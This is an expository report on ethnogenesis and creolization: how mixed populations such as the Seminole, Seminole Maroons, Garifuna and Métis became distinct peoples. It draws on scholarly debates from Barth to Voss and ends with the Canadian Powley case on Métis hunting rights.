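# Ethnogenesis and Creolization as the Formation of New Peoples from Mixture

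## What do ethnogenesis and creolization mean?

Ethnogenesis is the formation of a new people, and creolization is the formation of a new language or culture from several older ones in contact. Both can happen when groups that used to live apart trade, marry, work or fight alongside one another for so long that some of their descendants no longer fit into any of the older groups.

The Métis of western Canada are a well-known case. In the eighteenth century, French-speaking fur traders went west, lived with Cree women (the Cree are one of the largest Indigenous peoples of Canada) and had children with them. Some of these children grew up as Cree in Cree camps, and a smaller number went east and lived as French Canadians. Over the following generations, many of the descendants instead married one another and called themselves Métis, from a French word for "mixed", by which they meant a people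 that was neither French nor Cree. Did the French and the Cree live on in this people, or did something else take their place?

Even the date when a new people begins is open to argument. Peterson (1982), in *Ethnogenesis*, a study of an earlier mixed population around the Great Lakes, recorded the stock joking answer the Métis gave when asked when they began: "Nine months after the first White man set foot in Canada". By that answer, the first mixed child was the first member of a new people, but that child may have had nobody to share a new name with. Peterson dated the settlement and growth of the Great Lakes population to 1702–1815. The publisher of Peterson and Brown's *The New Peoples*, a later collection on the Métis, stresses that the book is about ethnogenesis, not racial mixture. Much of the vocabulary exists to distinguish mixing from becoming a people.

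### The basic terms

A people, or ethnic group, is a group whose members recognise one another, and are recognised by others, as belonging together by descent, history or way of life. In 1962 the American sociologist Lester Singer distinguished a social category, such as divorcees, whose members share a characteristic that affects how society treats them, from a social entity, such as a gang or an ethnic group, whose members also have patterned relationships, shared values and a sense of themselves as a group. By this distinction, the first children of traders and Cree mothers were a category whose descendants became an entity. *Immigrants, Ethnics, Americans*, which draws on Singer, lists the features of an ethnic group as shared values and tastes, loyalties and memories, structured relationships and a preference for marrying within the group. It treats each feature as a matter of degree,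 so a new people is unlikely to have an exact starting date.

Ethnogenesis can start from something other than mixture, such as a shared name and a shared political interest. *Ethnogenesis in Anthropology* (Matsuda, 2001) describes how Kenyans who had studied at Alliance High School in Nairobi in the 1940s invented the name Kalenjin (roughly "I'm telling you") for ten or so neighbouring groups in the Rift Valley, and how the name then spread among influential people at home. The peoples in the following sections formed from mixture. This report calls the older groups the parent peoples, and the group that formed from them and sees itself as distinct the new people.

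Geneticists use the term admixture for the combining of genetic ancestry from populations that had been separate. It depends only on who had children with whom. A population can be highly admixed without seeing itself as a new people, and members of a new people can differ widely in their ancestry.

Two more terms come from linguistics. A pidgin is a simplified contact language with no native speakers. Traders, sailors or plantation workers use it when they have no other language in common. A creole is a full native language that arose from contact between speakers of several languages. Children learn it first and can say anything in it. Haitian Creole, the mother tongue of nearly all Haitians, takes most of its vocabulary from French, which linguists therefore call its lexifier, but French speakers cannot automatically understand it. Linguists disagree over whether every creole began as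 a pidgin.

### How "ethnogenesis" changed its meaning

Voss (2008), in *The archaeology of ethnogenesis*, traces the concept to the mid-1800s, when it arose as a reply to writers who held that God had created pure races and that migration and interbreeding had spoiled them. The most notorious of these writers considered Germany the purest strain of an Aryan race and France and England degraded by Celtic and Slavic blood. Theorists of ethnogenesis answered that every modern nation had formed through repeated migration and contact, and that this was how civilization improved. Voss also notes that early users of the term applied it to children of intermarriage who could not claim membership in either parent's group, much like the traders' children.

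Tiesler (2021), in *The Conceptual History of Ethnogenesis*, gives a different starting point for the word. She searched JSTOR, a digital archive of journals and books, in November 2015 and found 3,997 items containing it. The oldest, from 1873, was a notice of the collected verse of Henry Timrod, a South Carolina poet. Timrod had written a poem called "Ethnogenesis" in February 1861, during the first Confederate Congress, to celebrate the Confederacy as a new nation. The two accounts need not conflict, since Voss traces an idea and Tiesler searched for a word in one archive. Scholars began to use the term descriptively only around the 1930s, in work on Latin America, and much of that early work sorted people by race.

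The nineteenth-century theory already implied an answer to the question about the Métis. Its proponents believed that each new ethnic form made earlier ones obsolete, so a new people was by definition a replacement. Nationalist scholars soon took the opposite approach and emphasized how much of an older people survived in a new one. According to Voss, they looked for the old "cultural core" of a modern nation and described France, for example, as essentially Roman or essentially Celtic.

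From the 1930s, ethnogenesis was the leading theory in much Soviet research on peoples, and most uses of the word in Western journals before the late 1960s referred to the Soviet theory. Its main exponent, Aleksandr Udaltsov, wrote against fascist race theory. He held that national characteristics, especially language, were fairly late products of shared material conditions, and he dismissed the "ancestral nation" as nationalist mythology. Yet, as Tiesler points out, Soviet researchers also assumed that an ethnic group, once formed, stayed stable and passed its social structure down the generations. That assumption suited a state that sorted its population into official nationalities. After the Soviet Union broke up, nationalists in the successor states used the same theory to argue for independence, and some also used it to argue for excluding other people.

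Singer's 1962 paper, "Ethnogenesis and Negro Americans Today", brought the word "ethnogenesis" into American sociology. He defined it as "the process whereby a people, that is an ethnic group, comes into existence". Earlier users had mostly described one ethnic group turning into another. Singer argued that African Americans, whose ancestors in America had at first been only a category, had become a people through their relationship with the dominant white population and their own response to it. He saw the civil rights movement, then under way, as a new stage in the process. He also saw ethnogenesis as part of a cycle. The sociologist E. K. Francis had proposed that ethnic groups expand, split and recombine, and Singer observed that the recombining is itself ethnogenesis, so a people can form from older peoples and later help form new ones. Tiesler finds this sequence too linear for people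 who hold two ethnic memberships at once, and her objection seems fair for many mixed families.

The anthropologist William Sturtevant brought the term ethnogenesis into the study of Native Americans with "Creek into Seminole" (1971), about a people that formed in Florida in the eighteenth century from Creek and other migrants. Matsuda thinks Sturtevant did little more than point out how the concept could explain a group's distinctiveness. Voss gives him more credit because he followed the process into the twentieth century and examined how government policy, missionaries and tourism were affecting Seminole identity. In her reading, both men shifted attention from the survival of language and custom to states, wars and economies.

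Most anthropologists now start from the definition of ethnogenesis that Jonathan Hill gave in a volume he edited in 1996 on the Americas between 1492 and 1992. Hill (2009) repeats it in *History, Power, and Identity*, an article that shares its main title with the volume. He defines ethnogenesis as peoples' simultaneous cultural and political efforts to create lasting identities for themselves amid "radical change and discontinuity". The changes he had in mind were conquest, epidemic, enslavement and forced removal. Matsuda even claims that where a conqueror tries to destroy a culture, ethnogenesis usually occurs too, as survivors regroup. In the 2009 article, Hill also adopts a phrase from James Clifford, a historian of anthropology, who described new Indigenous identities as a matter of "authentically remaking" older ones, not as wholly new or made up.

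Voss (2017), in *What's New?*, objects to this emphasis on continuity. She argues that archaeologists have stretched ethnogenesis to cover every community that persists through change, so the term no longer distinguishes the cases where something new appeared. She would reserve it for real ruptures in how people identify themselves. She also thinks the literature focuses too much on ethnogenesis as resistance by the weak, since people can use a new identity to dominate others as well.

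### How "creole" changed its meaning

The word "creole" comes through French from the Portuguese *crioulo*, which derives from a verb meaning to bring up. In the colonies of Spain, Portugal and France, it distinguished people born there from people who had arrived from elsewhere. At first it usually meant the locally born children of Europeans, though in colonial Louisiana it covered locally born people of any colour. The word referred to where a person was raised and did not imply mixture.

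"Creole" later came to mean different things in different places. After the United States took over Louisiana, English-speaking newcomers began to associate the word with mixed ancestry, and many white Creoles stopped using the name for fear that it would damage their social standing. In Suriname it now means the descendants of enslaved Africans, while in neighbouring French Guiana it can include anyone who has adopted a European way of life. In Trinidad it includes everyone except people of Asian origin.

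Writers were applying the adjective "creole" to languages by about 1748, and the noun became a name for languages in the later nineteenth century, because these were the languages of people born in the colonies. But the two uses diverged, and many Louisiana Creoles have spoken French, Spanish or English and no creole language. In the twentieth century historians and anthropologists extended the term to whole cultures. Kamau Brathwaite, a Barbadian poet and historian, wrote in 1971 of a "creole society" in Jamaica that Africans and Europeans had made between them under slavery. The Norwegian anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen defines a creole society more strictly, as one based at least partly on the mass displacement, often forced, of people who lose most of their old social and political organisation and have to improvise a new one from what they remember and what they meet. His definition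 excludes neighbouring peoples who slowly borrow from each other.

### What a parent people can pass on

A parent people can pass on four things to a new one: ancestry, a language, an upbringing with its customs, and a name with political standing. A name has political standing if a group can use it to hold land, sign or inherit a treaty, or have a government deal with the group as a body.

People can have one of these four without the others because they acquire them in different ways. Ancestry is fixed at conception. Language and custom come from whoever raises a child, kin or not, and an adult can learn both. A name with standing depends on outsiders as well as on the group, and a court or a ministry can grant or refuse it regardless of ancestry. People may also apply a name to earlier generations who did not use it. Abler, reviewing *The New Peoples*, remarks that many people now called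 Métis had ancestors who might not have known the word.

Voss's excavations at the Presidio of San Francisco, a Spanish colonial fort, show how much the four can differ. Spain counted the settlers as its own, but they came from villages in what is now northern Mexico and were mostly of Mexican Indian and African ancestry. A foreign visitor reported hearing Indigenous Mexican languages there as much as Spanish. Within two decades the settlers had dropped the racial labels of Spanish colonial law and were calling themselves Californios, after the place. Voss describes a descendant who shows a well-worn map of the villages in Spain he believes his ancestors came from, while documents she has read list them as *mulatos* and *indios* from mining towns in Sonora. She is not sure what to call the settlers, because "African" is accurate about descent but is also a name they had rejected two centuries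 earlier. The Californios also took part in colonizing the Native peoples around them, so they were not simply victims of empire.

### Three possible verdicts

A new people may continue its parent peoples, replace them, or do both. It continues them if it carries them on, perhaps alongside other groups that also do so. This doesn't require them to be the same people, so the Métis could continue the Cree without being identical to them. A new people replaces an earlier one if the earlier people ends and the new one does not carry it on. It does both if it continues one parent and replaces the other, or if it keeps some of what a parent had while the rest ends.

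Whether a mixed people continues its parent peoples or ends them depends partly on what happened to the parents. The French and the Cree both still exist, so the appearance of the Métis cannot by itself have ended either, whereas many of the peoples from whom slave traders took captives for the Caribbean left no separate community on the islands. The answer also depends on which of the four inheritances one counts. Almost any mixed people continues all its parents by ancestry, but it may continue none of them by name and standing. Francis's *The Nature of the Ethnic Group* adds that conditions necessary to a group in its early stages may change later without affecting its identity, and on that view a people might lose the things that made it and still be the same people.

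Scholars who agree about a people's history can still disagree about whether that people continues the older ones it drew on. Anthropologists use the word "neoteric", meaning recent, for peoples such as the Métis and the communities that people escaping slavery founded in the Americas. Voss reports that researchers regard such groups as having no direct antecedents. *Ethnogenesis and Ethnohistory of the Seminole Maroons*, on the Black communities allied with the Seminole, uses the anthropologist Nancie Gonzalez's idea that a neoteric society survives a calamity by patching together "bits and pieces". Those pieces came from earlier peoples, so the new society could also be seen as continuing them.

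## What turns a mixed population into a people?

Mixed ancestry is common, but most populations that have it never became separate peoples. Those that did usually married among themselves, raised their children in the group, and had their own livelihood or territory. Usually, both members and outsiders also regarded the group as distinct, and its members shared a name and remembered events they had lived through as their own history.

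### The steps from mixed descent to a people

Whom people of mixed descent marry often decides within two or three generations whether they become a separate people. A French trader's son who married into his mother's Cree camp would probably have Cree children, whereas one who married another trader's daughter would have children whose parents, aunts and cousins were also of mixed descent. Marrying within the group requires enough mixed families, because a few in a large village will mostly marry their neighbours, whatever they think of themselves.

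Children who grow up in the group learn its habits as the normal way to live. Their grandparents may have cooked one people's food and prayed in another's church as a compromise between husband and wife, but the grandchildren have known nothing else. A livelihood or a territory then gives them a reason to stay. People who can earn a living only inside one of the parent peoples tend to join it, while those who hold land, herds or a place in a trade can pass these on to their children as members of the new group.

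The remaining steps depend partly on other people. Neighbours, employers and officials may treat members as a separate kind of person, which can hold the group together even when some would rather leave. A war or an expulsion gives members a common past more recent than their separate ancestries. Once the group has a name, its members can speak as a body, and others can address them as one.

The order of these steps varies. Hu argues in *Approaches to the Archaeology of Ethnogenesis* that a group's awareness of itself as a people has several causes, none of them both necessary and sufficient, so similar changes can produce a new people in one place but not in another. Hu also borrows a distinction from the sociologist Charles Tilly that helps to date a people's origin. "Inscription" is the slow build-up of the relations and images that make up a boundary between groups, and "activation" is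 the point at which that boundary becomes central to how people organise their lives, often because something threatens the group's survival. A people may therefore have two plausible dates of origin, generations apart.

### Barth's argument that the boundary makes the group

Of these steps, the boundary has attracted the most theory. In 1967 the Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth brought about a dozen Scandinavian colleagues together in Bergen to compare neighboring ethnic groups. In *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries*, Barth (1969) disputed the usual definition of an ethnic group as a population that mostly reproduces itself biologically, shares basic values, communicates among its members, and is identified by itself and others as a distinct category. He thought only the last of these was critical. He regarded a shared culture as something an ethnic group tends to produce, and thought it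 a mistake to define the group by it.

One of Barth's reasons for not defining a people by a list of customs was that customs change. By that definition, ancestors who lived very differently would count as another people, yet historians of the group include them without hesitation. Another reason was that customs vary with circumstances. Pathans (also called Pashtuns) in the southern mountains told Barth that the Pathans of Swat, in the north, behaved so badly by Pathan standards that they were "no longer Pathan". The Swat Pathans' outward organisation did look more like that of their Panjabi neighbours. But when Barth explained how people in the north had to live, the southerners agreed that the Swat Pathans were Pathans after all, and grudgingly admitted that they themselves might act the same way there.

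Ethnic boundaries could also persist while people crossed them. Barth's colleague Gunnar Haaland had worked in Darfur, in Sudan, among the Fur, who were farmers, and the Baggara, who were Arabic-speaking cattle nomads. Fur households that accumulated some wealth found little to invest it in at home, so some left their fields and took up herding. Access to farmland came with membership of a Fur village and access to grazing came with the herding life, so households that changed their livelihood changed most other things too. Villagers dealt with the new nomads as they dealt with any Baggara, buying milk and arranging for manure, even when these nomads still spoke Fur and had relatives in some village.

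Barth explained such persistence by the rules that govern contact between groups. Members may, for example, trade with outsiders but keep marriage and religion to themselves, so the groups can stay in contact for generations without merging. In his best-known sentence, he directed attention to "the ethnic boundary that defines the group, not the cultural stuff that it encloses". On his account, a people persists as long as it maintains a distinction between members and outsiders, even if its customs, its organisation and the signs that mark the distinction all change. He added that tracing the history of an ethnic group is therefore different from tracing the history of a culture, since much of what a group does today need not come from what it did earlier.

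Barth's theory suggests that a mixed population becomes a new people when a new boundary appears. He thought people must sort one another into exclusive categories and accept that different standards apply to each. He conceded that this explains how cultural differences last but not why they arise.

Emberling (1997), in *Ethnicity in Complex Societies*, prefers "difference" to "boundary", because a boundary suggests a wall between groups whose members in fact share occupations, ranks and other ties. The anthropologist A. P. Cohen proposed "frontier" for some cases, meaning a grey zone where one identity shades into another. Many mixed populations began in such a zone, and the question is why a boundary formed there.

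A more serious objection is that Barth says too little about what a group inherits. In *Ethnic groups, boundaries and beyond*, a review written for the fiftieth anniversary of his book, Eriksen and Jakoubek are surprised that Barth and his colleagues paid so little attention to the belief in shared descent, which is central to most ethnic groups. They also report that Richard Jenkins, who studied the conflict in Northern Ireland, replied that the "cultural stuff" matters because being a Catholic or a Protestant there means something to people. Barth later conceded that his group had underestimated the state and dismissed cultural meaning too quickly. Eriksen and Jakoubek still accept his central point that boundaries rest more on presumed differences than on objective ones.

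The objection seems to identify a real limit of Barth's theory without refuting it. Barth did give descent a role, since he held that an ethnic label classifies people by an identity that their origin and background are presumed to fix. But he was concerned with what people believe about their origin and how they act on it, and his theory mostly leaves out what their grandparents actually taught them. It is therefore useful for determining whether a people exists, but much less useful for determining whose heirs they are.

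### The Seminole

The Seminole of Florida formed out of Creek migrants from Georgia, perhaps some remnants of earlier Florida peoples, and people who had escaped slavery. Historians still dispute the last group's relationship to the others.

The earlier Florida peoples had begun to merge before the Seminole existed. Spain built missions in northern Florida and coastal Georgia from the late sixteenth century, and the English had destroyed them by 1706. Stojanowski (2011), in *Social Dimensions of Evolutionary Research*, measured teeth from the mission cemeteries and from older burials, because tooth size is highly heritable and teeth survive well in the ground. He compared the Apalachee, Guale and Timucua, who spoke different languages, at three periods. Between 1600 and 1650 the three populations grew less alike than before the missions, as expected when epidemics shrink communities and people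 marry close to home. Between 1650 and 1700 they became much more alike, although their numbers were still falling. Random change in small populations would have kept pushing them apart, so he concluded that people had started to marry widely outside their own groups.

He describes the result as a new Catholic Indian identity. Teeth are good evidence of who had children with whom, but much weaker evidence of what the parents called themselves. He points out that these communities also came to share types of pottery, diets and Christian burial. No priest, official or foreign visitor recorded a name for them. They seem to have gone through several of the steps toward becoming a people, including marriage, upbringing and an outside power that treated them all as "Indians", but the English attacks scattered, enslaved or killed them before a firmer identity could form.

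In the usual account, the Seminole originated when bands of discontented Lower Creeks moved from Georgia into a nearly empty northern Florida in the early to mid-eighteenth century. Stojanowski argues that the first settlers, in the 1710s and 1720s, included former mission people who were going home. They settled in the two places where the mission population had been largest, and they had ties to the Apalachee. He acknowledges that few scholars accept any such connection, and the Seminole themselves appear content with the later origin. His argument is a reasonable conjecture based on where people settled and to whom they were related, without evidence from Seminole teeth to confirm it.

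The migrants who became the Seminoles had a territory with good pasture, and they lived by cattle, crops and the trade in deerskins. As among the Creeks, children belonged to their mother's clan, so a Seminole woman's child belonged to the group whoever the father was. Distance weakened the Creek leaders' control, and by the end of the century the bands had become a separate political body. The name "Seminole" probably comes from the Spanish *cimarrón*, a word for runaway animals and people that is also the source of the English "maroon". According to Stojanowski, Spanish and English observers gave them the name.

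For a time the American government did not accept that the Seminole were separate from the Creeks. The Treaty of Payne's Landing, which officials obtained from some Seminole leaders in 1832, provided for moving the Seminole west of the Mississippi and reuniting them with the Creeks. Most refused to go, and the Second Seminole War (1835–1842) followed. By its end the army had deported most of the Seminole to what is now Oklahoma, but several hundred held out in southern Florida, and their descendants call themselves the "unconquered people". *Nativism, Resistance, and Ethnogenesis of the Florida Seminole Indian Identity* (Weisman 2007) traces the modern identity of the Florida Seminole to this war. Weisman argues that the threat of extinction strengthened the ties within clans, and looks for signs of this in pottery, in military buttons found at Seminole sites and in evidence that clans exchanged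 wealth at ceremonies. His date is decades later than the usual one, but both fit Tilly's distinction, since the boundary had built up over the eighteenth century and the war activated it.

### The Seminole Maroons

Maroons are people who freed themselves from slavery, and their descendants. Politika's *Maroons and their Communities in the Americas* lists semi-independent Maroon communities that still exist in Suriname, French Guiana, Jamaica, Belize, Colombia and Brazil. In Florida, people fleeing plantations in Carolina and Georgia founded villages near Seminole towns. Many gave a Seminole leader part of their harvest in return for protection, and some Seminole leaders owned Black people outright. Mair (2020), in *The mildest form ever known upon earth?*, argues that Black people's experiences among the Seminole varied before 1835, and says the extent of their integration is still debated.

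The Maroons and the Seminoles fought the same enemy. BlackPast's *The Black Maroons of Florida (1693-1850)* describes how American troops under Andrew Jackson destroyed Maroon, Seminole and Creek communities in 1818, after which the survivors moved further south and many Black Seminoles left for Andros Island in the Bahamas. Both groups fought again in the Second Seminole War, but a shared war did not make them one people. Descent through the mother probably helped keep them apart, since a child whose mother had no clan had no ready place in a Seminole town. They also remember the war separately. Monaco's *Whose War Was It?* responds to African American claims to the war as heritage by reaffirming that it was first of all the Seminoles' war. An event can help make a people only if its members regard it as theirs, and two peoples can claim the same event.

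Scholars have disagreed about how much the Seminole Maroons owed to earlier peoples. Nancie Gonzalez, who classed them as "neoteric", thought that such groups borrowed and invented rapidly and were essentially "without roots". According to *Ethnogenesis and Ethnohistory of the Seminole Maroons*, Kenneth Bilby, an anthropologist who worked with Maroons in Jamaica and French Guiana, disagreed. He preferred the term "cenogenic" for small societies that the expansion of capitalism had created by uprooting people. He agreed that these societies were new, and he thought they were bound to be original because their founders had to draw on several pasts at once. But he denied that abrupt formation prevents people from handing on a great deal of cultural knowledge. He thought the defining mark of these societies was how much their history, and their awareness of it, mattered to how they saw themselves.

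The two positions are closer than the phrase "without roots" suggests. Gonzalez's "bits and pieces" came from a cultural heritage, so she did not think the founders started with nothing. They lacked an earlier community that had continued as a body, with its own leaders and rules of membership, and she seems to be right about that. No single African people moved into the Florida swamps and took a new name. Bilby is right that the individual founders did not forget what they knew when they escaped. They spoke a creole related to that of the Carolina and Georgia coast, and some gave their children African names. Barth separates a group's history from a culture's history, which allows for both claims, since a group's boundary can be new while much of the culture inside it is old.

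Hu's account of the Aluku, a Maroon people of French Guiana and Suriname, also supports Bilby. The Aluku began as scattered communities of escaped people, each with its own rituals and stories. Worshipping a common set of oracles drew the communities together, and they then united politically, which helped them resist the colonial powers. Religious practice therefore existed before the Aluku were a people and helped to form them.

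### The Garifuna

On the Caribbean island of St Vincent, people of African and Indigenous descent merged much more fully into one people. The island's Indigenous inhabitants, whom Europeans called Caribs, kept colonists out for most of the seventeenth century. Some Africans came ashore from wrecked slave ships, in 1635 according to Garifuna tradition, and others escaped from Barbados and other islands. Many of them were men who had children with Carib women. The children learned their mothers' language and the Carib ways of growing cassava, fishing and burying the dead. In time their descendants were numerous enough to marry among themselves. They held much of the windward, eastern side of the island, where they farmed and traded with the French. Outsiders called them Black Caribs to distinguish them from the people they called Yellow or Red Caribs.

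One people formed on St Vincent and two in Florida, from what looks like the same combination of Indigenous communities and people escaping slavery. A likely reason is where the children grew up. In Florida, most Black families lived in their own villages and spoke their own language, while on St Vincent the children of African fathers grew up speaking Carib. The difference is one of degree, since some Black people joined Seminole families and a separate Carib population remained on St Vincent.

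Britain acquired St Vincent in 1763, and British planters wanted the windward land. The Black Caribs fought them until the two sides signed a treaty in 1773, and fought again, with French help, from 1795. After they surrendered, the British interned nearly 5,000 of them on the barren islet of Baliceaux, where about half died, mostly of disease. Officials sorted the prisoners loosely by colour. They let those who looked more Indigenous return to St Vincent, and in 1797 they shipped the rest some 1,700 miles to Roatán, an island off Honduras. About two thousand people landed there, and their descendants spread along the coast of Central America.

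The deportation became the central event of Garifuna history, much as the Second Seminole War did for the Seminole in Florida, and many Garifuna stress that their ancestors were never slaves. Their name comes from a name the Caribs used for themselves, although Garifuna ancestry is largely African. Lopez Oro (2021) calls the Garifuna Black Indigenous peoples whose ethnogenesis lies in the Lesser Antilles, the island chain that includes St Vincent, and treats cities such as New York and Houston as part of their geography today. Most of them now live far from where they became a people, which is consistent with Barth's theory because a boundary does not need a territory. But the theory would have applied equally well if they had kept nothing of the Carib language, which would have been a great loss to the Garifuna themselves.

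### When mixed descendants join a parent people

Mixed descendants often become members of one parent group, so no new people forms. Some groups welcome outsiders. The Yao, a hill people on the southern fringe of China, took them in at the high rate of about one in ten per generation, according to research that Barth cites. A Yao household would buy a child, adopt it as kin and include it in the rites for the ancestors, because extra hands made the household richer and its head more influential. The Yao population became steadily more mixed by descent but remained Yao.

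In the United States, a mixed population became a people by compulsion. Virginia's colonial assembly ruled in 1662 that a child inherited its mother's status, slave or free, so the children of white men and enslaved women were slaves. Later rules counted anyone with a known African ancestor, however distant, as Black. Custom enforced this "one-drop rule" long before states such as Virginia wrote it into law in the early twentieth century. Most Black Americans have some European ancestry, and in many other societies people with the same ancestry would belong to a separate group.

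Such a group did begin to form. In Charleston, free men of mostly mixed descent founded the Brown Fellowship Society in 1790, with its own burial ground. The free people of colour in New Orleans had property and schools and tended to marry one another, so they had taken most of the steps that the Seminole and the Garifuna took. But once slavery had ended and segregation had begun, white people did not respect the boundary between them and other Black people. Homer Plessy, a New Orleans man with one Black great-grandparent, was arrested in 1892 for sitting in a railway carriage reserved for whites, and in 1896 the Supreme Court upheld the segregation law. The census stopped counting "mulattoes" after 1920. Some people of mixed descent escaped the rule by passing as white, which usually meant cutting themselves off from their relatives. Others kept a distinct Creole identity in Louisiana, though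 the state treated most of them as Black.

The same rule helped to form a different people. Barth observed that groups shunned by the majority, such as executioners and collectors of night soil in Europe, rarely developed enough internal life to become full ethnic groups. Black Americans did, with churches, schools, newspapers and political movements of their own. Singer had this development in mind when he called African Americans a people in the making. Their African ancestors came from many peoples, and the rule that kept those of mixed descent from forming a separate new people drew them into this one.

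## Are the Métis a mixture or a people in their own right?

The mixed families of the Canadian prairies remained a distinct group, unlike those of New Orleans, who lost their distinction from other Black Americans once white people refused to respect it. Since 1982, Canada's constitution has named the Métis as an Aboriginal people alongside the Indians (now usually called First Nations) and the Inuit. Canadians still use the word in two ways. Some apply it to anyone with both European and Indigenous ancestors, while others mean a particular people with its own history, territory and governments. Hunting rights and federal money can depend on which meaning a court or ministry uses.

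### From fur-trade families to a nation

The fur trade drew European men into the region. The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in London in 1670, traded from posts on Hudson Bay and hired many of its men in Scotland, especially in the Orkney Islands. Traders from Montreal, who employed French-speaking canoemen, came overland through the Great Lakes, and in the 1780s many of these traders joined together in the North West Company. Men from both companies married Cree, Ojibwe and Assiniboine women "in the custom of the country", usually without a priest. These marriages gave traders relatives who would bring them furs and gave the women's families better access to the goods at the posts.

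Distinct Métis cultures emerged only gradually from these marriages. In a 1996 report that the Supreme Court of Canada quoted in *R. v. Powley* (2003), the Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples, a federal inquiry, attributed much of this development to the work mixed families did. They became the interpreters, guides and freighters of the fur trade, and on the plains they supplied its food by hunting buffalo and making pemmican, a mixture of dried meat and fat that kept for months and that canoe crews could eat as they travelled.

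Pemmican also caused the first fight that the Métis remember as their own. In 1812 Scottish settlers began to arrive at Red River, where Winnipeg now stands, on land that the Hudson's Bay Company had granted to Lord Selkirk. They went hungry, and in January 1814 their governor forbade anyone to take pemmican out of the district. He later forbade hunters to chase buffalo on horseback near the colony. These orders threatened the Métis hunters' living and the North West Company's food supply, and the company's officers encouraged the hunters to think of the country as their own. On 19 June 1816 Cuthbert Grant, the son of a Scottish trader and an Indigenous mother, was leading a party with a load of pemmican past the colony when a new governor, Robert Semple, came out with a couple of dozen men to confront them. The fight, at a place called Seven Oaks, killed Semple, about twenty of his men,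 and one man on Grant's side. A government commissioner later concluded that one of Semple's men had probably fired first.

Selkirk's supporters said that the North West Company had invented the "new nation" for its own purposes. The company did have an interest in it, but the nation outlasted the company. Métis people still know the song that Pierre Falcon, Grant's brother-in-law, made about the victory. In 1821 the North West Company merged with its rival, the Hudson's Bay Company. The enlarged company dismissed many of its men, who moved to Red River with their families. An 1870 census counted about 12,000 people there, almost 10,000 of them of mixed descent. Roughly 5,700 of these spoke French and were mostly Catholic, and roughly 4,100 spoke English and were mostly Protestant. The English speakers more often called themselves "half-breeds", then an ordinary word and now an offensive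 one. The two groups may not always have thought of themselves as one people.

The summer buffalo hunts gave the Métis practice in governing themselves. Alexander Ross, a retired Scottish trader who rode with the hunt of 1840, recorded 1,210 carts and 1,630 men, women and children. Before setting out, the party elected ten captains, one of them in overall command, and agreed on a set of laws. Nobody could run buffalo on a Sunday or start before the general order. For a first offence the captains' men cut up the offender's saddle and bridle, and for a third they flogged him. An armed crowd of hunters also ended the Hudson's Bay Company's legal monopoly in practice. In 1849 the company prosecuted Guillaume Sayer for trading furs on his own account, and a few hundred Métis surrounded the courthouse. The jury found him guilty, but the company asked for no punishment, and the crowd went home shouting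 that trade was free.

In 1869 the Hudson's Bay Company agreed to transfer its territory to Canada without consulting the people who lived there. Métis riders stopped a Canadian survey party that October, and in November Louis Riel, a 25-year-old Métis who had studied in Montreal, led the seizure of the company's fort. He set up a provisional government with delegates from French- and English-speaking parishes, which sent negotiators to Ottawa. His government also executed Thomas Scott, a Protestant from Ontario, which caused lasting anger in that province. The negotiations produced the Manitoba Act of 1870, which created a province and set aside 1.4 million acres for the children of Métis families. Officials took more than a decade to distribute the land and made many mistakes, while new settlers came to dominate the province. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Crown had failed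 to carry out the grant honourably.

Many Métis families had moved west by then, some of them to Batoche on the South Saskatchewan River. Ottawa did not settle their land petitions, and in 1884 the Métis brought Riel back from exile in Montana. In March 1885 he declared another provisional government. Canadian troops took Batoche in May after four days of fighting, and Canada hanged Riel for treason in November. Some Cree bands, starving after the buffalo had disappeared, also fought the Canadians that spring, but under their own leaders and for their own reasons. For decades afterwards, many Métis families found it safer not to say they were Métis.

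### The moose at Sault Ste. Marie

The case that settled the legal meaning of "Métis" came from Ontario, some 900 kilometres east of Red River. On 22 October 1993, Steve Powley and his son Roddy shot a bull moose near Sault Ste. Marie. Ontario allotted the right to hunt adult moose by lottery, and neither man had a licence. Instead, Steve Powley attached a handwritten tag to the animal's ear, giving the date, time and place of the kill, his membership number in a Métis association and a note that the meat was for the winter. Conservation officers came to the house the same day. The province did not enforce the lottery against "status Indians", the people registered under the federal Indian Act, but it recognised no Métis right to hunt for food. The Powleys argued that they had one under section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which affirms the "existing aboriginal and treaty rights" of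 Aboriginal peoples. Three Ontario courts agreed with them, as did all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada in September 2003.

The judges held that "Métis" in section 35 refers to distinctive peoples who, besides their mixed ancestry, developed their own customs, way of life and recognisable group identity, separate from those of their forebears on either side. It doesn't cover everyone with mixed Indian and European heritage. The judges noted that the section refers to Métis "peoples", but left open whether Canada has one or several. They also declined to decide whether the Métis of Sault Ste. Marie were a people in themselves or part of a larger one. They needed only to identify a community, which they defined as a group of Métis with a distinctive collective identity who live in the same area and share a way of life.

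The Powleys therefore had to prove that such a community had existed historically and still did. Two historians, Arthur Ray and Victor Lytwyn, assembled the evidence. The French had set up a trading post there in 1750, and the people named in the Hudson's Bay Company's journals for the 1820s were overwhelmingly Métis. In 1846 a government surveyor, Alexander Vidal, mapped the settlement. Ray concluded that by then the people of mixed ancestry had a sense of their own identity and that both Indians and whites recognised them as separate. This comes close to the boundary that Barth thought essential to an ethnic group. The trial judge dated the community's origin to the mid-seventeenth century, but the evidence that the Supreme Court summarised for that period is of a Jesuit mission and competing fur traders, and the evidence for a separate people comes from the nineteenth century.

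Showing that the community still existed was harder, because the trial judge described it as largely an "invisible entity" from the mid-nineteenth century until the 1970s. After treaties in 1850 opened the area to settlement, some Métis moved onto Indian reserves and others to the edges of town. Lytwyn found them in the censuses of the 1860s to the 1890s, still living off the land and water, and explained the gaps partly by their reluctance to identify themselves after the Riel resistances. The judges accepted that the community "went underground, so to speak, but it continued". They also held that the required continuity is mainly one of practices, here hunting for food, so a group can pass the test even if its institutions lapsed.

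The judges set three tests for individual claimants and called on Métis organisations to make them more standard. Claimants must identify as Métis, and must not have begun doing so recently to gain a right. They must show that their ancestors belonged to the historic community by birth, adoption or other means, though the Court refused to set a minimum proportion of "blood". The present community must also accept them. For the judges, this meant taking part in its culture over time, and a membership card from a political organisation was not enough. The Powleys met all three tests. Some of their ancestors had lived on a reserve and taken treaty payments, but the judges held that one family's decision to accept such benefits did not end the community's separate rights.

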